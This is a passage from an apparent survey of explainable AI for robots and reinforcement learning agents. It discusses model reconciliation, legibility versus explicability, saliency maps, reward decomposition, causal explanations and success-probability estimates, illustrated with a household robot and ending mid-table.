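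An error in the robot's belief has the same effect. If its camera has not detected that the door is already open, the robot will give a valid argument for keeping its gripper free to open it.

Krarup and colleagues mention a project to automate drilling in which the users' questions changed. At first the users asked mainly about the task model as a whole, to check that it was correct. They asked about particular actions and alternatives only after they trusted the model. The owner of a household robot rarely gets to inspect its task model, and may have a different model of the kitchen without knowing it.

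## What if the person and the robot hold different models of the task?

Suppose the kitchen robot is holding a cup when its owner asks it to put the cup in the closed refrigerator. The robot sets the cup on the counter, opens the door, picks the cup up again and puts it inside. The owner thinks the robot can open the door with a full gripper, so they expected two actions instead of four. If they ask why the robot didn't open the door first, a planner that tests their alternative will report that no such plan exists. This answer is correct, but it doesn't tell the owner that the robot needs an empty gripper to open the door.

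### Correcting the person's model

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) trace a person's confusion about a robot's plan to a difference between the person's and the robot's models of the task. Their method, model reconciliation, leaves the robot's plan as it is and corrects the person's model. Krarup and colleagues also assume that the models may differ, but in their method the person adds conditions to the robot's model.

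The definition of an explanation needs four ingredients:

- $M^R$ is the robot's task model.
- $M^H$ is the person's model of the same task, as the robot estimates it.
- $\pi^*$ is the robot's plan, which is the cheapest one in $M^R$.
- $C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of a plan $\pi$ in a model $M$, and is infinite if the plan doesn't work in that model. $C^*_M$ is the cost of the cheapest plan in $M$.

An explanation $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of corrections. Each correction changes one item in the person's model, such as a precondition, an effect, a cost or a fact about the starting state, so that it agrees with the robot's model. The robot looks for the smallest set that makes its plan optimal for the person too:

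$$\mathcal{E}_{\min} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{E}} |\mathcal{E}| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*,\, M^H + \mathcal{E}) = C^*_{M^H + \mathcal{E}}$$

The later book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines an explanation as an update to the person's model that makes the robot's optimal plan optimal there too. Showing that the plan works would not be enough, because the owner can see that four actions will get the cup into the refrigerator and wants to know why two won't.

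In the kitchen, the two models differ in two places. The robot's model says that opening the door requires a free gripper, and the owner's doesn't. The owner also thinks the battery is full, when it is half empty. Half a charge is ample for this job, and no action in the task model depends on it. If every action costs 1, the possible explanations compare as follows:

| What the robot tells the owner | Cheapest plan in the owner's model | Robot's plan in the owner's model |
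|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 |
| The battery is half empty | 2 | 4 |
| Opening the door requires a free gripper | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

The third row has the smallest set that works, so the robot should mention the gripper and leave out the battery.

The robot could avoid the comparison by reporting every difference between the models, but in a real home there might be hundreds. It could instead report only the differences that concern actions in its plan. That would work here, since the plan includes opening the door. It would fail if the owner wrongly expected the robot to push the door open with its elbow, because the plan doesn't include that action, so the robot would never mention it.

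### Corrections that stop working

A minimal explanation can fail when the person learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which has to carry a block to another place. Before driving, it must tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. The person knows none of this and wonders why the robot tucks its arm. The single correction that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the plan.

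Later the person finds out that driving also requires a lowered torso. They still don't know that tucking the arm lowers it, so they expect a separate action for the torso, and the plan they had accepted looks wrong again. The robot could have avoided this by instead explaining at the start that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. If the person then learned that the arm must be tucked as well, the plan would still be optimal, because tucking the arm meets both conditions.

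Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *minimally complete* if it is the shortest that works now, and *minimally monotonic* if it is the shortest that no further correction can overturn. The sentence about the gripper is both, since learning about the battery can't make the four-action plan look worse. When the two differ, the shorter explanation is enough for a visitor who will never see the Fetch robot again, but someone who works with it every day would be better served by the longer one.

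### The search for corrections

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program searches through versions of the person's model:

1. It starts with $M^H$ and no corrections.
2. It applies one correction, has a planner compute the cheapest plan in the resulting model, and compares its cost with that of the robot's plan.
3. If the costs differ, it tries other corrections and then larger sets, and stops at the first set that makes the costs equal.

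Two differences give four sets to consider, as in the table, but ten give 1,024. The program saves some time by first trying corrections to actions that appear in the robot's plan or in the plan the person would expect. To find a minimally monotonic explanation, it instead starts with the robot's model and puts the person's errors back for as long as the robot's plan stays optimal. The robot then has to correct the errors that the program can't put back.

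Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on standard planning problems after randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the person's model. On four problems about stacking blocks, the search took 2 to 19 seconds when the models had three differences, and 48 seconds to almost two hours when they had ten. In two of the three kinds of problem, the robot had to mention only one to three of the ten differences. In the third kind, deliveries, it had to mention at least four of the five differences, so there was little to gain from the search.

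A faster version replaces the test for optimality with simpler checks, such as whether every action in the plan contributes to a later one. On two of the delivery problems, it cut the time from about 100 seconds to 36. But it returned three corrections where the exact search needed five, so a person who heard them might still think of a better plan. For tasks with continuously changing quantities, the exact test isn't available in general, which is one reason Sarwar questions whether an explanation has to show that the plan is optimal.

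### How people use the corrections

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the idea with a mock search-and-rescue task (*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, 2018). A robot moves through a damaged building while its human commander watches from outside with an old map. Rubble has blocked some paths and new ones have opened, so the best route on the robot's map may look absurd on the commander's.

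In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. The 12 people who only had to show that each route was correct and optimal mostly marked every difference. The 10 who also had to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Participants were more convinced that the map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added notes, some of which compared the route's cost with that of alternatives.

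In the second experiment, 27 other people played the commander. For each route, they had to decide whether it was the best one or just a workable one. They gained 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly answered correctly. But the experimenters had supplied both maps, so the robot had an exact model of each participant's beliefs.

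### When the robot doesn't know what the person thinks

A household robot isn't told what its owner believes about doors and grippers. If it wrongly assumes that the owner knows about the gripper, it will find nothing to correct and give no explanation. The original method also assumes that the person can work out the best plan from a corrected model as well as the planner can. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) treats difficulty with this reasoning as a separate problem, *inference reconciliation*. A person who has every fact right may still need help following the reasoning, such as a comparison with another plan. The survey also reports that people value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory, so counting corrections isn't enough to decide which explanation to give.

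One solution is to learn from other people's reactions. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) describes a warehouse robot that sometimes detours to a station to recharge or to have a fragile box inspected. The researchers wrote seven short messages about the task and showed 45 online participants the robot's movements step by step, with a growing number of the messages. Participants marked the steps they found inexplicable. Using the answers of 38 of them, the researchers trained a program to predict whether a step will puzzle someone, given the messages that person has received. It scored 0.935 in cross-validation (testing on answers held back from training).

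The robot can then pick the messages that take the least effort to convey and should clear up the person's confusion, without writing down the person's model. In the fragile-box case, the program predicted that the robot would only have to say that fragile boxes need inspection at the station. The robot didn't have to add that this box was fragile, because people could infer it. A formal comparison of the two models would have required both facts. However, the researchers had taught all participants the same facts beforehand and excluded seven people who found nothing puzzling at the start. In a home, a child, a guest and the robot's owner may start with different ideas about the task.

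Another solution is to take the person's question as evidence of what they believe. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup, a language model picks out the action and the object. The program then checks whether the robot's model includes this kind of object, whether the action is possible after all, whether the robot has located such an object in the room, and whether a precondition is unmet. If asked why it can't open the refrigerator, such a robot could find the unmet precondition and mention the gripper without estimating $M^H$.

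The user can also correct the robot, which matters because every correction in the original method agrees with the robot's model. If that model is wrong, the person will learn the robot's mistake. On the wheelchair robot, the user can say that the microwave is actually open, and the program overwrites the robot's belief. A mistaken user can introduce an error in the same way.

Besch and colleagues ran 40 recorded situations three times each. The answers were correct in all cases where the robot had failed to locate an object, and in 79% of those where a precondition was missing. Many of the failures came from odd names in the robot's database, such as "ikea_bagganas", the product name of a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. Adding a glossary raised the 79% to 92%. A model given only the camera image and general information about the robot did worse on every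 test. One of the researchers graded the answers, and so did the language model that had generated them, though their grades agreed closely. The researchers have not yet tested whether the system helps its users. It explains only why a single action is impossible, and they leave explanations of why a whole plan is the best one to future work.

### Acting as the person expects

A robot can also reduce the need for explanations by behaving differently. Baier and colleagues distinguish three kinds of behaviour that help an observer:

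- **Explicable behaviour** avoids confusion because it fits what the person thinks the robot should do. They credit this idea to Zhang and colleagues (2017).
- **Predictable behaviour** is behaviour that a person can foresee, as in work by Fisac and colleagues (2020).
- **Legible behaviour** communicates what the robot intends, as in work by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013).

For a plan, explicable means that the plan works in the robot's model and costs about as little as possible in the person's:

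$$C(\pi, M^H) \approx C^*_{M^H}$$

The robot with the cup has no such plan. The two-action plan its owner expects would fail at the door, so the robot has to explain.

A robot's motion is predictable if a person who knows the robot's goal would expect that motion, so $P(\text{motion} \mid \text{goal})$ is high. It is legible if a person who doesn't know the goal can infer it early from the motion, so $P(\text{goal} \mid \text{motion so far})$ is high. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to mean that the person understands the robot.

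Suppose two cups stand close together on the counter and the robot reaches for the right one. It can move its gripper straight towards the cup or begin with a wide swing to the right. An observer who thinks both cups equally likely targets might judge the first half-second of movement like this, with invented numbers:

| Start of the movement | Probability if the target is the right cup | Probability if the target is the left cup | Observer's belief that it is the right cup |
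|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60% |
| Wide swing | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.02) ≈ 91% |

The straight path is more predictable, since an observer who knew the target would expect it three times as often as the wide swing. The swing is more legible, because the robot would hardly ever begin that way if it were reaching for the left cup. Someone who had just asked for the right cup would probably find the swing odd, but someone about to reach for a cup themselves would find it useful.

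Legibility usually costs the robot something. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, measured the cost for a reinforcement learning agent that walks through tunnels with obstacles and patches of coloured floor. Each policy has a favourite colour, and the observer has to guess which policy the agent is following. They adjusted the agent's Q-values:

$$Q_{\text{leg}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \beta \log P(\pi \mid s,a)$$

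Here $P(\pi \mid s,a)$ is the probability that a simulated observer assigns to the agent's real policy after seeing the action. Its logarithm is never positive, so an action loses value if it would suit another policy better. As $\beta$ rose from 0 to 5, the legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.51, while the chance of getting through a tunnel without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%. Most of the gain in legibility came by $\beta = 1$, where the score was 0.48 and the success rate was 95%. These were numerical tests, so they don't establish how much better a human observer would guess the policy.

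The same principle applies to a robot that announces its plan in words. In another experiment, Persiani and Hellström ordered the announcements so that listeners heard the most informative planned actions first. People guessed the robot's goal much sooner than when they heard the actions in order. The most informative actions were usually those that directly achieved part of the goal, so the robot with the cup should begin with "I'm going to put it in the refrigerator" rather than "I'm going to put it down".

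### A longer route or a longer explanation

Often the robot can choose between acting as expected and explaining itself. Say it has to fetch something from the lounge. The route through the dining room takes 20 seconds and the route through the hall takes 30, but the owner thinks the dining-room door is locked. The robot can take the shorter route and mention that the door is open, or take the longer one and say nothing.

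Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, make this choice part of planning. Their program looks for a plan and a set of corrections together. The plan must work for the robot and be optimal in the person's corrected model. Among the pairs that meet these conditions, the program minimises

$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha \left( C(\pi, M^R) - C^*_{M^R} \right)$$

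The first term counts the corrections, and the second measures how much more the plan costs than the robot's best one. $\alpha$ sets how many corrections a unit of extra cost is worth. The dining-room route scores 1, for one correction and no delay. The hall route scores $10\alpha$, for no corrections and a ten-second delay. The robot therefore takes the dining-room route and explains if $\alpha$ is above 0.1, and goes through the hall if $\alpha$ is below 0.1.

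A rover on Mars with little bandwidth would have a low $\alpha$. Sakai and Nagai point out that a rescue team may have no time for explanations, whereas a household robot usually has time for them.

In the search-and-rescue study, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and required an average of 2.5 corrections. Compromise routes averaged a cost of 8.5 and one correction, while fully explicable routes required no corrections but had an average cost of 16. These averages come from partly different maps, so they show the trade-off only roughly, but always doing what people expected would have greatly increased the cost of the robot's routes.

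It would not have prevented every request for an explanation either. Participants asked for one about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map. The researchers attributed this partly to the game's scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the mental effort of checking a route. The formula counts corrections and the robot's costs, but not that effort.

### Learned policies

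Model reconciliation needs a task model to correct the person's model against, and many learned policies don't have one. Baier and colleagues found that very little work had applied the idea to reinforcement learning by 2026. Sreedharan and colleagues extended the definition to Markov decision processes, where the corrections concern transition probabilities, rewards, the discount factor or the starting states. They also distinguished explaining a whole policy from explaining behaviour the person has just watched, which planning researchers had treated as the same problem. To explain a whole policy, the robot may have to justify actions in situations that almost never arise. For observed behaviour, it only needs corrections that make the steps reasonably likely under some optimal policy. Their definition still assumes that the robot has a model it can explain from.

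Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, avoid this problem by giving the model to a separate program, the explainer. Their example is a simulated taxi that drives to a petrol station before collecting its passenger, while the observer expects it to go to the passenger first. The explainer changes the taxi's environment and trains the taxi again. When it lets the taxi drive through walls, the taxi still goes to the petrol station, so the walls don't explain the detour. When it lets the taxi drive without fuel, the taxi goes straight to the passenger. The observer was probably unaware that the taxi needed fuel.

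The method works even if the agent learned without a model, but the explainer needs at least an approximate model and a set of changes to it that are meaningful to the observer. The explainer also has to retrain the agent for each change it tries. This is feasible for a simulated taxi, but a robot that learned to grasp through long practice would need a good simulator before the method could explain its behavior.

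*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a related method that generates a situation in which the agent would have done what the person wanted. In a study, this made participants better at identifying what in the environment had caused a failure. The method helps people revise their idea of the agent, but it doesn't identify the particular false belief behind their question.

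Correcting a person's model of the task won't fix some false beliefs about learning agents. *Grounding Insight* (2026) examined 816 statements by people who had watched such agents learn. Many mistook exploration, in which the agent tries actions to see what they lead to, for random behaviour, or concluded that the agent wasn't learning at all. Someone who thinks this may still have the right states, actions and rewards in mind, because their mistake is about the learning algorithm, which is not part of the task model.

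## How can one action of a learned policy be explained?

Suppose the kitchen robot has learned by practice to carry drinks through the house. On its way to the lounge, it comes to a table. It could turn right, through a narrow gap between the table and an occupied chair, or take the longer way round to the left. It turns left, and its owner asks why. The robot's network gives a Q-value of 3.5 for turning left and 2.5 for turning right, but the owner can't learn anything about chairs or spilled drinks from these numbers.

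### The map of XRL

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) sort XRL methods into three groups. Feature importance methods identify the features of the current state that affected an action, such as the person in the chair. Learning process and MDP methods look for past experiences or parts of the decision problem that led to the behaviour, such as a collision during practice or the penalty for collisions. Policy-level methods describe long-term behaviour, for example that the robot avoids narrow gaps whenever it carries a drink.

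In the second group, one method records the training steps that most influenced individual decisions. Milani and colleagues find it unclear how an engineer should use this information to remove an unwanted behaviour. Another method finds the training steps whose removal would greatly change the estimated Q-values. These steps can show what kind of experience the robot lacks.

In a survey, Saulières classifies explanation methods by what they explain and how. He counts 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a recorded sequence of actions. Saulières suspects that this imbalance comes from research on classifiers, where most methods explain either one decision or the whole model.

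The two surveys classify some methods differently. Milani and colleagues place decision-tree policies under feature importance, because a person can read off the features behind each action, while Saulières counts them as policy explanations. For questions about a single action, such as the owner's question about one turn, Saulières finds two main approaches. Feature importance accounts for 54 works, and another 31 justify the action by its expected outcomes, which may be future states, rewards or further actions.

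### Saliency maps for policies

Saliency methods for classifiers also work on a policy network that takes images as input, with actions in place of labels. One method described by Saulières blurs parts of the image and produces two maps, one for the choice of action and one for the network's estimate of how good the situation is.

These two maps can differ, as a small example with invented numbers shows:

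| Covered part of the image | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 2.5 | Left |
| The person in the chair | 3.5 | 4.5 | Right |
| The lamp beside the table | 2.5 | 1.5 | Left |

Covering the person changes the action, but covering the lamp lowers both Q-values by 1, so the robot still turns left. A map of the Q-value for turning left would mark the lamp and not the person, although only the person affected the choice. To explain why the robot turned left rather than right, the engineer has to map the difference between the two Q-values.

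Even a map of the difference doesn't reveal the purpose of the turn. It would mark the person whether the robot turned left to avoid a collision or because it had learned to keep away from people, who slow it down. The rewards would differ in the two cases, but masking measures only how the scores depend on the image.

Maps don't always help people predict what an agent will do, either. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, showed people scenes from Pac-Man, either as screenshots or as maps of the objects that mattered to the agent. Both groups were equally good at predicting the agent's moves, but the maps changed how people read particular scenes. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to go left, almost all of them because of a cherry there, while 60% of the map group expected it to continue downwards.

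### Testing what people read into the maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

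They then tested three such explanations. Covering pixels produces images that the game could never display, so they used a version of the Atari games in which they could move objects. If an agent has learned to respond to an object, the agent's saliency map should still mark that object after they move it.

Atrey and colleagues tested a popular explanation of how agents play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to this explanation, agents learn to aim at a gap in the wall, or tunnel, so that the ball can reach the top rows. The saliency map strongly marked such a tunnel, which seemed to support the explanation. But the marking weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the original pattern. The agent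 therefore had no general habit of attending to tunnels, though it could still have learned to aim at one in a particular place.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as they highlighted the agent's character. The researchers then changed the displayed score, for example by holding it constant or replacing it with random numbers. The agent collected less reward, usually because it died early, which confirmed that the score mattered. But the maps looked much the same whether the agent did slightly or much worse, so an engineer couldn't have used them to judge how harmful the dependence was.

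The third explanation was that the agent watched for nearby enemies, since these seemed to have higher saliency. The researchers found no substantial relationship between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, and moving enemies closer had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't establish an explanation alone. They tested only one kind of agent on two games, so the results might differ for other agents. In the kitchen, the engineer can use the map to choose what to test. If it marks the person, the engineer can ask them to stand up and move away, then see whether the robot turns right.

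### Splitting the Q-value into rewards

Reward decomposition addresses the question of purpose more directly. Engineers often build a reward from several parts, such as a bonus for progress and a penalty for collisions, and then add them into one number. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the parts separate during training. The agent learns a Q-value $Q_c$ for each type of reward $c$, and the ordinary Q-value is their sum:

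$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

For the robot at the table, invented values might be:

| Reward type | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Collision | −1 | −3.5 | +2.5 |
| Energy | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Comfort | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.5 | +1 |

Turning left loses 3 points of expected progress but gains on everything else. The robot could show the last column as a bar chart, but a person might find the chart hard to read with ten or more reward types.

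Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which begins with the smallest set of advantages whose sum is strictly greater than the total disadvantage, here 3. Collision alone gives 2.5 and collision with comfort gives exactly 3.0, so neither is enough. Collision and energy give 3.5, so they form the set.

The second half of the explanation lists the disadvantages that make every advantage in the set necessary. Without energy, the smaller of the two advantages, the set would be worth only 2.5. That is less than the progress loss of 3, so the collision advantage alone would not have been enough. The full explanation is that the robot turned left because the predicted collision risk and energy use were lower, even though the predicted progress was also lower. The explanation omits comfort because the preference holds without it.

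### Components that mislead

These reasons are only as good as the learned components, and some training methods produce wrong ones. An older method, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), trains each component as if no other reward existed. Suppose that after a turn the robot can either wait or drive on:

| Next action | Progress | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive on | 8 | −2 | 6 |

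HRA takes the best value in each column, 8 for progress and 0 for collision. It thus credits the robot with the progress of driving on and the safety of waiting, which no single action offers. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead first find the action with the best total, here driving on, and use its value in every column:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+)\right), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

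They prove that this rule leads to the correct components if the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action often enough. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but in a small grid world where they could calculate the correct values, the networks they trained with this rule came very close to them.

In the same grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points and walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its component Q-values showed that the agent avoided the treasure because taking it would end the episode, while any other action seemed to let the agent still collect both the treasure and some gold elsewhere. The total Q-value alone would not have revealed this mistake.

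A third method, SARSA, learns the value of the agent's behaviour during training, including its random exploratory moves. The trained robot no longer makes these moves, but the components still include their effects. The collision value of −3.5 for turning right could therefore partly reflect random swerves during training, which would lead the owner to overestimate the danger.

### What people learned from bars and maps

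In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people without AI training. The participants watched an agent in a simplified strategy game choose which of four objects to attack. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw reward bars, saliency maps, or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack before they saw its choice and any explanation. At the end they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

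The group that saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither ($p = 0.005$, where $p$ is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also did better than those who didn't ($p = 0.012$). The corresponding difference for saliency maps was not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 ($p = 0.086$).

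Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging its allies even when it attacked enemies. Anderson and colleagues traced this to a version of SARSA, a method whose values include the effects of random actions taken during training. The agent had sometimes attacked allies at random during training, and its values still included those penalties, even though the trained agent appeared never to attack allies if it had another option.

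The explanations were less useful for prediction. Results varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved over time. On three of the decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. Some participants with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen, while those with neither could guess that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

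At another decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted wrongly. The agent's own health was decisive there, and people could learn this more easily from the saliency maps. The owner of the drinks robot might likewise need to know both that it avoids collisions and that it has seen the person. But most decisions in the study had a time limit of eight minutes, and an owner standing in the hallway won't have that long to study the answer.

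### Causal chains

Reward bars show which rewards the robot expects but not how an action leads to them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) adds this link with an action influence model, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show how one variable affects another when the agent takes a certain action. Each arrow belongs to an equation that predicts the new value of a variable.

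Their main example is an agent that plays a reduced version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. When the agent builds a supply depot, the number of depots rises. This affects how many units it can have, which in turn affects how many enemy units and buildings it destroys. The program builds an explanation from this chain in three steps:

1. For "why?", it follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. In a long chain, it keeps the variable that the action changes directly and the variables just before the rewards, and omits the others.
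2. For "why not?", it also simulates the conditions under which the other action would be the best choice.
3. It compares the two chains and reports only the differences.

Someone might ask why the agent didn't build barracks. The agent has one supply depot, but it would have three in the simulated conditions for building barracks. The program answers that building a supply depot is better because the agent needs more of them to reach its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. The drinks robot could say that turning left leaves more space around the chair, which makes a collision less likely.

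A person has to draw the arrows that show the direction of each causal relationship, and the program learns the equations during training by fitting them to stored experience. Madumal and colleagues consider drawing the arrows much easier than learning a complete model of the environment, and their equations only need to be accurate enough for explanations.

A study tested the explanations on 120 people who watched the StarCraft agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Puiutta and Veith (2020), reports that people predicted the agent's actions significantly better and were more satisfied with these explanations than with two alternatives, but did not trust the agent significantly more. This doesn't mean the explanations failed, since someone who understands an agent better may find good reasons to distrust it.

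The graph describes how actions affect the game, but the policy network may have used other information to choose actions. The researchers therefore tested in six environments whether their model could predict the agent's next action. Puiutta and Veith call its accuracy reasonable. Accurate prediction supports the explanation but doesn't prove that it is faithful, because two different processes can lead to the same action.

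Methods that learn to imitate human explanations carry a greater risk. Researchers collect sentences in which people justify an agent's actions, then train a program to produce similar ones. Milani and colleagues warn that the program's sentences may be plausible but invalid, and may increase trust without justification.

In a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Madumal and colleagues combined the causal chains with decision trees that represent the agent's policy. They based the design partly on 240 explanations from an experiment with people. These explanations can refer to a later action that the present one makes possible, much as opening the refrigerator in a plan can be explained by the later step of putting the cup in.

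### Situations in which the agent would act differently

A counterfactual state explains why the robot did not turn right by showing a similar situation in which it would have. Saulières found only five works that explain actions this way, three of which use a neural network to generate the altered image.

As with classifiers, the altered image has to be realistic. In one example from Ms. Pac-Man, the agent moves right and the person wants to know when it would move left. An early method produced an image with no Ms. Pac-Man in it, so the agent's choice of "left" there is no use as an explanation. A later method produced one with her safely in the left part of the maze.

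For the robot at the table, a useful image might show an empty chair. If the robot would turn right in that scene, the owner can understand the cause without numbers or graphs.

### The probability of success

In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) suggest that a robot could justify an action simply by stating how likely it is to complete the task afterwards. They estimate this probability in three ways.

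The first way uses memory. During training, the robot counts how often it took an action in a given state and how many of those attempts were in episodes that ended in success. If it turned left 50 times in that state and 40 of those attempts were in successful episodes, the estimated probability of success is 80%. The counts include failures from early in training, so the estimate can be too low for the trained robot. This method also requires a great deal of memory.

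The second way is to learn a separate value $P(s,a)$ alongside the Q-value:

$$P(s,a) \leftarrow P(s,a) + \alpha\left(\varphi + P(s',a') - P(s,a)\right)$$

Here $\varphi$ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. There is no discount factor, so a success counts in full however long it takes.

The third way calculates the estimate directly from the Q-value. If the robot receives a reward $R$ only at the end, $n$ actions from now, then $Q$ is about $R\gamma^n$. Cruz and colleagues convert this into

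$$\hat{P} = (1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R} + 1\right)$$

The method replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1, and $\sigma$ is the share of randomness in the robot's movements. It needs no extra memory or training, but its result isn't really a probability. Suppose $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0$. A task that always succeeds after 20 more actions has a Q-value of about 0.12, and the formula gives 54%. A single action that succeeds half the time, with no penalty for failure, has a Q-value of 0.5, and the formula gives 85%, so the owner would hear that this action is more likely to succeed than the task that always does.

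In a simulated house with six rooms, the three estimates were similar. After 50 practice runs, the memory method estimated that a robot in the first room had a 70% chance of success if it went right and 48% if it went left. By 300 runs, the estimates for all actions had become nearly equal. The formula agreed with the memory method more closely than the separately learned values did. This agreement is weak support for the formula, because the researchers had chosen its shape to fit the other two methods.

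They also used the formula for a simulated robot arm that sorted six objects from camera images. With it, they could explain that the arm had grabbed an object because this gave it a 59% chance of sorting everything correctly, compared with 38% for moving left. The memory method was not feasible there, so they could not check these percentages against a count. The arm also earned rewards for individual objects, whereas the formula assumes a single reward at the end.

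Even an accurate probability doesn't show when something might go wrong. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) breaks down an action's expected outcomes by time step. Its method learns these predictions for the chosen action and for alternatives, so a person can compare them. At the table, it might show that most of the collision risk from turning right occurs in the first two seconds, while the robot passes the chair. The owner could then see that moving the chair would help. The researchers report accurate predictions in their experiments and suggest that engineers could also use the predictions to adjust the reward.

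### What a real robot can supply

Most of these methods come from games, where the software knows every object's position and can replay a scene as often as necessary. A robot in a house has to make do with less:

| Explanation | What it needs | Whether a robot has it |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | An image as input and a network that the engineer can run on altered copies | Usually, if the policy uses a camera; joint angles and forces need another kind of feature ranking |
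| Reward bars | Q-values for both actions, learned separately for each reward type | Only if the engineers kept the types apart in training |
| Causal chain | Measured variables, a causal graph and stored experience | Some variables, such as battery charge; the graph needs extra work |
| Counterfactual image | A program that generates realistic scenes | Not normally part of the robot |
| Probability of success | A clear test of success and either recorded outcomes or an additional learned value | Yes for tasks such as reaching a table, less easily for "tidy the room" |

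Q-values can be a problem even when the rewards are separable, because some robots learn a policy that outputs motor commands directly, without estimating the value of every alternative. Their actions are also often continuous. A gripper could move right by 2 centimetres or by 2.1, so someone must decide which movement counts as the alternative in "why not right?".

Researchers have reduced some of these requirements. Saulières lists three works that learn the causal graph instead of using a hand-drawn one, including one that handles continuous actions, with a simulated lunar lander as its example. For reward bars, Saulières cites Iucci and colleagues (2021), who compared two actions related to a robot's speed across four reward types in human–robot collaboration. Comparing only two speeds avoids the problem of infinitely many alternatives.

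Cruz and colleagues also tried their method on a physical robot performing the same navigation task. After one move, the user heard either that the robot had gone right because of a Q-value of 0.744, or because it had a 95.8% chance of reaching the table. The second explanation is easier to understand, but the researchers describe the test as a proof of concept and say they need further experiments with people before they can draw meaningful conclusions.

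## How can a person learn what a learned policy will do in general?

An owner who knows why the kitchen robot turned left at the table still doesn't know what it will do at the top of the stairs. They need a global explanation of its policy to predict that. Nobody can review every state, so researchers show people a few well-chosen episodes, turn the policy into rules that people can read, or trace the robot's usual behavior back to its training.

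### Choosing which moments to show

The owner could watch a video of the robot at work, but an hour of driving along an empty corridor would teach them little. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, present an algorithm that picks out the moments when the agent's choice matters most. It defines the importance of a state as the gap between the highest and the lowest Q-value:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

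Suppose the robot can choose between three actions, and at the edge of the stairs one of them would send it over. With invented Q-values, the two places compare as follows:

| State | Q-values | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus second-highest |
|---|---|---|---|
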